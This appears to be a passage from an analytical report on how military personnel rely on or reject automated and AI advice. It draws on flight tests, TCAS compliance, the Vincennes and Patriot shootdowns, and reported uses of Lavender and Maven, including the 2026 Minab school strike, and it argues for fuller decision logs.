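A few researchers have measured trust in combat automation during real flights. The Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US military research agency DARPA, began with software that fought simulated dogfights and later moved to real aircraft. In tests that DARPA described in 2021, a pilot in the back of an L-29 training jet managed a simulated battle while a safety pilot in front carried out an AI's flight commands. This made it look as if the AI was flying the aircraft.

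Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's bodily responses, and the researchers compared how often the pilot looked outside to check on the aircraft with how much time the pilot spent on the battle. Unlike a questionnaire, this captures what the pilot does while the machine is in control. When Ranes and colleagues tested Army aviators, questionnaire answers did not predict their use of automation. But a pilot may look outside out of habit, or stop looking because the battle task is demanding. Heart rate is even harder to interpret, since tight turns strain the body regardless of the pilot's trust.

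In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take control but did not need to. A safety pilot who leaves the controls alone while an AI flies close to another jet is relying on it to avoid a fatal collision, a risk no survey can reproduce. However, these were test pilots who knew the system well and whose whole job was to watch it. The main results that DARPA and the Air Force announced were about how safely the AI flew, so they don't show whether pilots rely on it as much in the air as in a simulator. The tests also didn't include the danger of an enemy trying to shoot the pilot down.

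### How far the comparison extends to targeting

Aviation has several advantages that targeting often lacks, the first being a stable task. An order to climb means the same thing on every flight, and European rules require one version of the TCAS software, so a study can remain useful for years. Targeting software changes frequently, and an enemy who learns how it identifies targets will try to deceive it.

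Aviation also keeps records that an army may lack. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft can transmit it to the ground, and radar shows what the aircraft did next and how close it came to the other one. After a strike, the army may never learn who was in the building, so it may not know whether the AI was right.

Finally, pilots train in simulators regularly throughout their careers, so they have usually rehearsed the response to a resolution advisory even if they go years without a real one. An officer, by contrast, might receive a new targeting system shortly before a war and learn its weaknesses by using it.

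Even with all these advantages, simulators greatly overestimated how promptly pilots would act, so there is little reason to expect a 12-minute survey to predict rates of reliance in war. Expectation, unnecessary alerts, competing information and the drawbacks of changing course explain much of the gap, and fear itself had little to do with it. These factors would also affect an officer in a safe headquarters, and researchers can build all of them into a study.

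Pilots' neglect of TCAS advisories does not show that officers will neglect a targeting system's advice, because the consequences of error differ. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary advisory usually changes altitude by a few hundred feet and suffers some inconvenience, while ignoring a necessary one can be fatal. In targeting, obeying a wrong recommendation can kill people, and rejecting a right one may only delay a strike. The Patriot crew's situation was closer to the pilot's, because they thought that waiting could be fatal.

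The effect of existing plans is more likely to carry over. Pilots were much less likely to comply when an advisory reversed what they were doing. If officers behave similarly, they will readily accept an AI's recommendation to strike a building they already suspected and resist a warning that it is full of civilians. A log that recorded only approvals would make them look trusting in the first case and sceptical in the second, even though they followed their own judgment both times.

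Armies could find out how officers rely on AI in war by logging their first answers as well as their final ones. Airlines are moving towards similar routine measurement. IATA planned to add EUROCONTROL's lenient measure of compliance to its shared flight-data system in 2025, so that airlines could monitor their own crews. Pilots' reports alone would have missed most of the pilots who responded too weakly, because they probably thought they had obeyed.

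## What the record of real operations shows

Armies rarely publish logs of how their personnel use machine advice in war, so most of the evidence comes from investigations of disasters and from people who talked to journalists. These sources describe a crew who fired because a machine wrongly reported an attack, a crew who misread correct information from a machine, and officials who reportedly ignored a computer's warnings. Real danger evidently doesn't guarantee that people check what is on the screen, but we can't tell from these cases how often they fail to check.

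| Case | What the machine indicated | What people did | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | Reported a descending fighter and fired | A gun battle, with under a minute left to decide |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An incoming anti-radiation missile | Fired | An apparent attack on the crew, with about a minute to decide |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Ordered launchers to "ready", which let the system fire | An apparent missile attack |
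| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | People suspected of being militants | Allegedly approved targets after brief checks | Alleged demand for more targets |
| Maven and Minab, 2026 | Reportedly, a school's site as a target | Struck the site | First day of a large campaign |

### What Aegis displayed on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and displays data about them on the crew's consoles. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft but the crew did not seem to recognise this. In their paper on the West Point cadets, they go further and say the crew rejected a correct identification, which they call an example of algorithm aversion.

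The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this. It reconstructs the flight from the ship's data tapes, which show that Aegis correctly recorded a steady climb from take-off until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet. Aegis also received a Mode III identification code, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. An operator had labelled this one "unknown-assumed enemy", so the crew had no "airliner" label to reject.

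The wrong label that the crew believed came from a colleague rather than the computer. One operator was checking codes on a separate device and left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. Someone else then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. The Mode III code did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. An officer had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late.

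The crew did go against correct data on altitude. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the console in front of him showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Meanwhile, other crew members were radioing warnings to the aircraft that gave its correct altitude, first as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some of these warnings addressed it as an Iranian fighter. Nobody seems to have noticed from the four altitudes that the aircraft was climbing.

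This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because nobody appears to have distrusted Aegis. The senior officers trusted their colleagues and didn't know that the system's data contradicted them.

The crew was under extreme pressure. Seven minutes passed between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the captain spent most of them on a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously fit the data to the attack he expected. That is plausible, but they already knew there had been an error when they looked for its cause. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Sides was not in the gun battle, but the aircraft was not heading towards it either,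 so comparing the two ships can't isolate the effect of stress.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether reading the altitude correctly would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before, and captains had since received clearer authority to fire before anyone shot at them. Failing to stop an attacker now counted for more in the calculation described earlier about when to fire, so the captain could have doubted the F-14 label and still fired.

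### Patriot crews and their orders

The Tornado shootdown is a better example of automation bias, because the crew acted on a wrong label. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew also had little to check the label against, because their main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

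But the crew were also following the rules of engagement for self-defence. A crew obeying those rules would have fired even if they doubted the label, so the firing is better evidence of what the Army had told them to do than of how much they trusted the machine.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. The second shootdown began when radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. Experiments in which people accept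 or reject advice do not test for this kind of mistake, because it involved no decision to accept a label on an aircraft.

Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and led a study of the shootdowns after the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes automation bias among the operators but puts much of the blame on the system's designers and on those who trained its crews through rote drills. Hawley had a stake in being proved right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the training.

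### Lavender and the Israeli experiment

The reports from Gaza are closer to what critics of military AI fear. In the account excerpted by Longreads, Israeli intelligence officers said anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had given sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, although it knew that about 10% of the names were errors. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

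The Israeli military denied this in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, which could be true even if officers often broke that rule.

Kahn and colleagues doubt that approvals took only seconds. Citing a later article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If a commander decides that a list with 10% errors is good enough, an officer who approves a name quickly may simply be carrying out that decision. The commander would then be the one mainly relying on the machine, and may still be relying on it too much.

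By contrast, participants in the experiment with Israeli personnel were wary of machine intelligence. They might still have approved most of the machine's proposals, but the Gaza reports describe so little checking that the difference from the experiment needs explaining.

Orders are probably the best explanation for the short checks in Gaza, since commanders set the standard, according to both the anonymous officers and the later reporting. Participants in the experiment were asked for their own judgment. If orders explain the short checks, targets that human analysts nominated under the same rules should have received equally short ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to test this.

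Tempo alone is a less convincing explanation. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, and checking them for ten minutes each takes about 6,200. Twenty officers working 12 hours a day could finish the longer checks in 26 days, though the number of officers is hypothetical and nobody has said how many of the names went through this check. An army that wanted careful checks could therefore have assigned people to do them. But if commanders demanded a certain number of targets a day, the effect of tempo is hard to separate from the effect of orders.

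Repetition may also matter, because participants in an experiment judge a limited number of strikes, while an officer at war may approve hundreds and gradually stop looking for errors. This fits the evidence that people check less when a machine is consistently accurate, but researchers would have to follow the same officers for months to confirm it.

Participants' wish to look careful in front of researchers could also explain the result, but only if they particularly wanted to seem wary of AI, perhaps because they had read about Lavender. The comparison with human analysts should mostly cancel out a general wish to seem humane.

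Another possibility is that the testimony is unreliable. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate, and officers who object to a policy may remember its worst moments most clearly. But even if the real figure were two minutes, the relaxed standard for checking that the officers described would still need explaining.

Finally, the tasks were different. Officers reportedly used the 20-second check to confirm a target's sex, while participants in the experiment judged whether a strike was justified given the civilians it might harm. An officer could easily treat these decisions differently, particularly if someone else was responsible for weighing the harm to civilians.

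### Maven and the school in Minab

US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran, giving senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, while a UN mission put the number at 157. An initial military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. Four months after the strike, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings.

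The most consistent explanation is old information. According to Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing*, preliminary findings were that the military used seven-year-old data, which did not show that a building next to a Revolutionary Guard base had become a school. At least one analyst had raised the problem with a colleague years before, but officials kept revalidating the site as a target. This part of the failure could have happened without AI.

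Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played any part (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other officials said they had looked into AI and thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The article also says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to find points of interest but did not directly create targets.

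By September, the reported explanation had changed. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts among the causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. These allegations come from people who may have seen the evidence, but they are not published findings.

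Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too much on the machine. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

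Another report describes officials ignoring correct alerts from a machine. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it.

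If this account and Bloomberg's are both true, people accepted a computer's bad recommendation and rejected a computer's good warning about the same building. An experimenter would classify the first as automation bias and the second as algorithm aversion. But both responses let the work continue, so the officials may have been in a hurry, whatever they thought of the software. Similarly, pilots were least likely to follow a collision warning when it meant reversing what they were already doing.

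Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More verification should catch more outdated files, but if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored alerts they already had.

### Why disasters can't supply a reliance rate

An experimenter can count the wrong recommendations that people reject, but in war these usually leave no trace.

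Hawley reports that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 0.005%. The crews look reckless by the first figure and almost perfect by the second, but neither figure measures how often they relied on the system.

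To calculate how often crews accepted Patriot's wrong threat labels, one would need to know how often the system wrongly labelled something as a threat and gave a crew the chance to disagree. Crews accepted every wrong label if the Tornado was the only such case, but only 5% if there were 19 others and crews rejected them all. A crew that hesitated for a few seconds and saw the label change might never have reported the error.

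Investigators are also more likely to examine some errors than others. Britain and the United States both investigated the Tornado because they knew at once that an allied aircraft was missing. When a strike kills the wrong person in Gaza, the army may never find out. It is also easy to miss the mistake when an officer rejects a correct recommendation and the target escapes, because there may be no victims to prompt an inquiry.

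### The logs that would help

The Vincennes is the best documented of these cases because its tapes survived. Several crew members remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes show it was at almost 13,000. Investigators from the U.S. Department of Defense traced one of these memories to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, honest witnesses could have convinced the inquiry that the airliner had been diving towards the ship. But the investigators could not recover what the captain and two other senior officers had done at their displays, so nobody knows whether the captain looked at the altitude.

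For Lavender and Maven, the most useful logs would cover every recommendation, including the many uncontroversial ones. They would record what the screen showed, which evidence the officer opened and for how long, and what the officer decided. The viewing times alone could largely settle the dispute about 20-second approvals in Gaza. Researchers could test CNN's account of Minab with a list of the alerts that officials dismissed. To calculate how often people follow wrong advice, they would also need later assessments of who or what was at each target, and ideally the officer's answer before seeing the recommendation.

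Neither Israel nor the United States seems to have published such logs. The Pentagon released only a summary of the Defense Science Board's report on Patriot and classified the rest. Members of Congress say the officer investigating Minab submitted an initial report in April 2026, but that Central Command held on to it. KEYT reported that lawmakers still had not seen it despite repeated demands.
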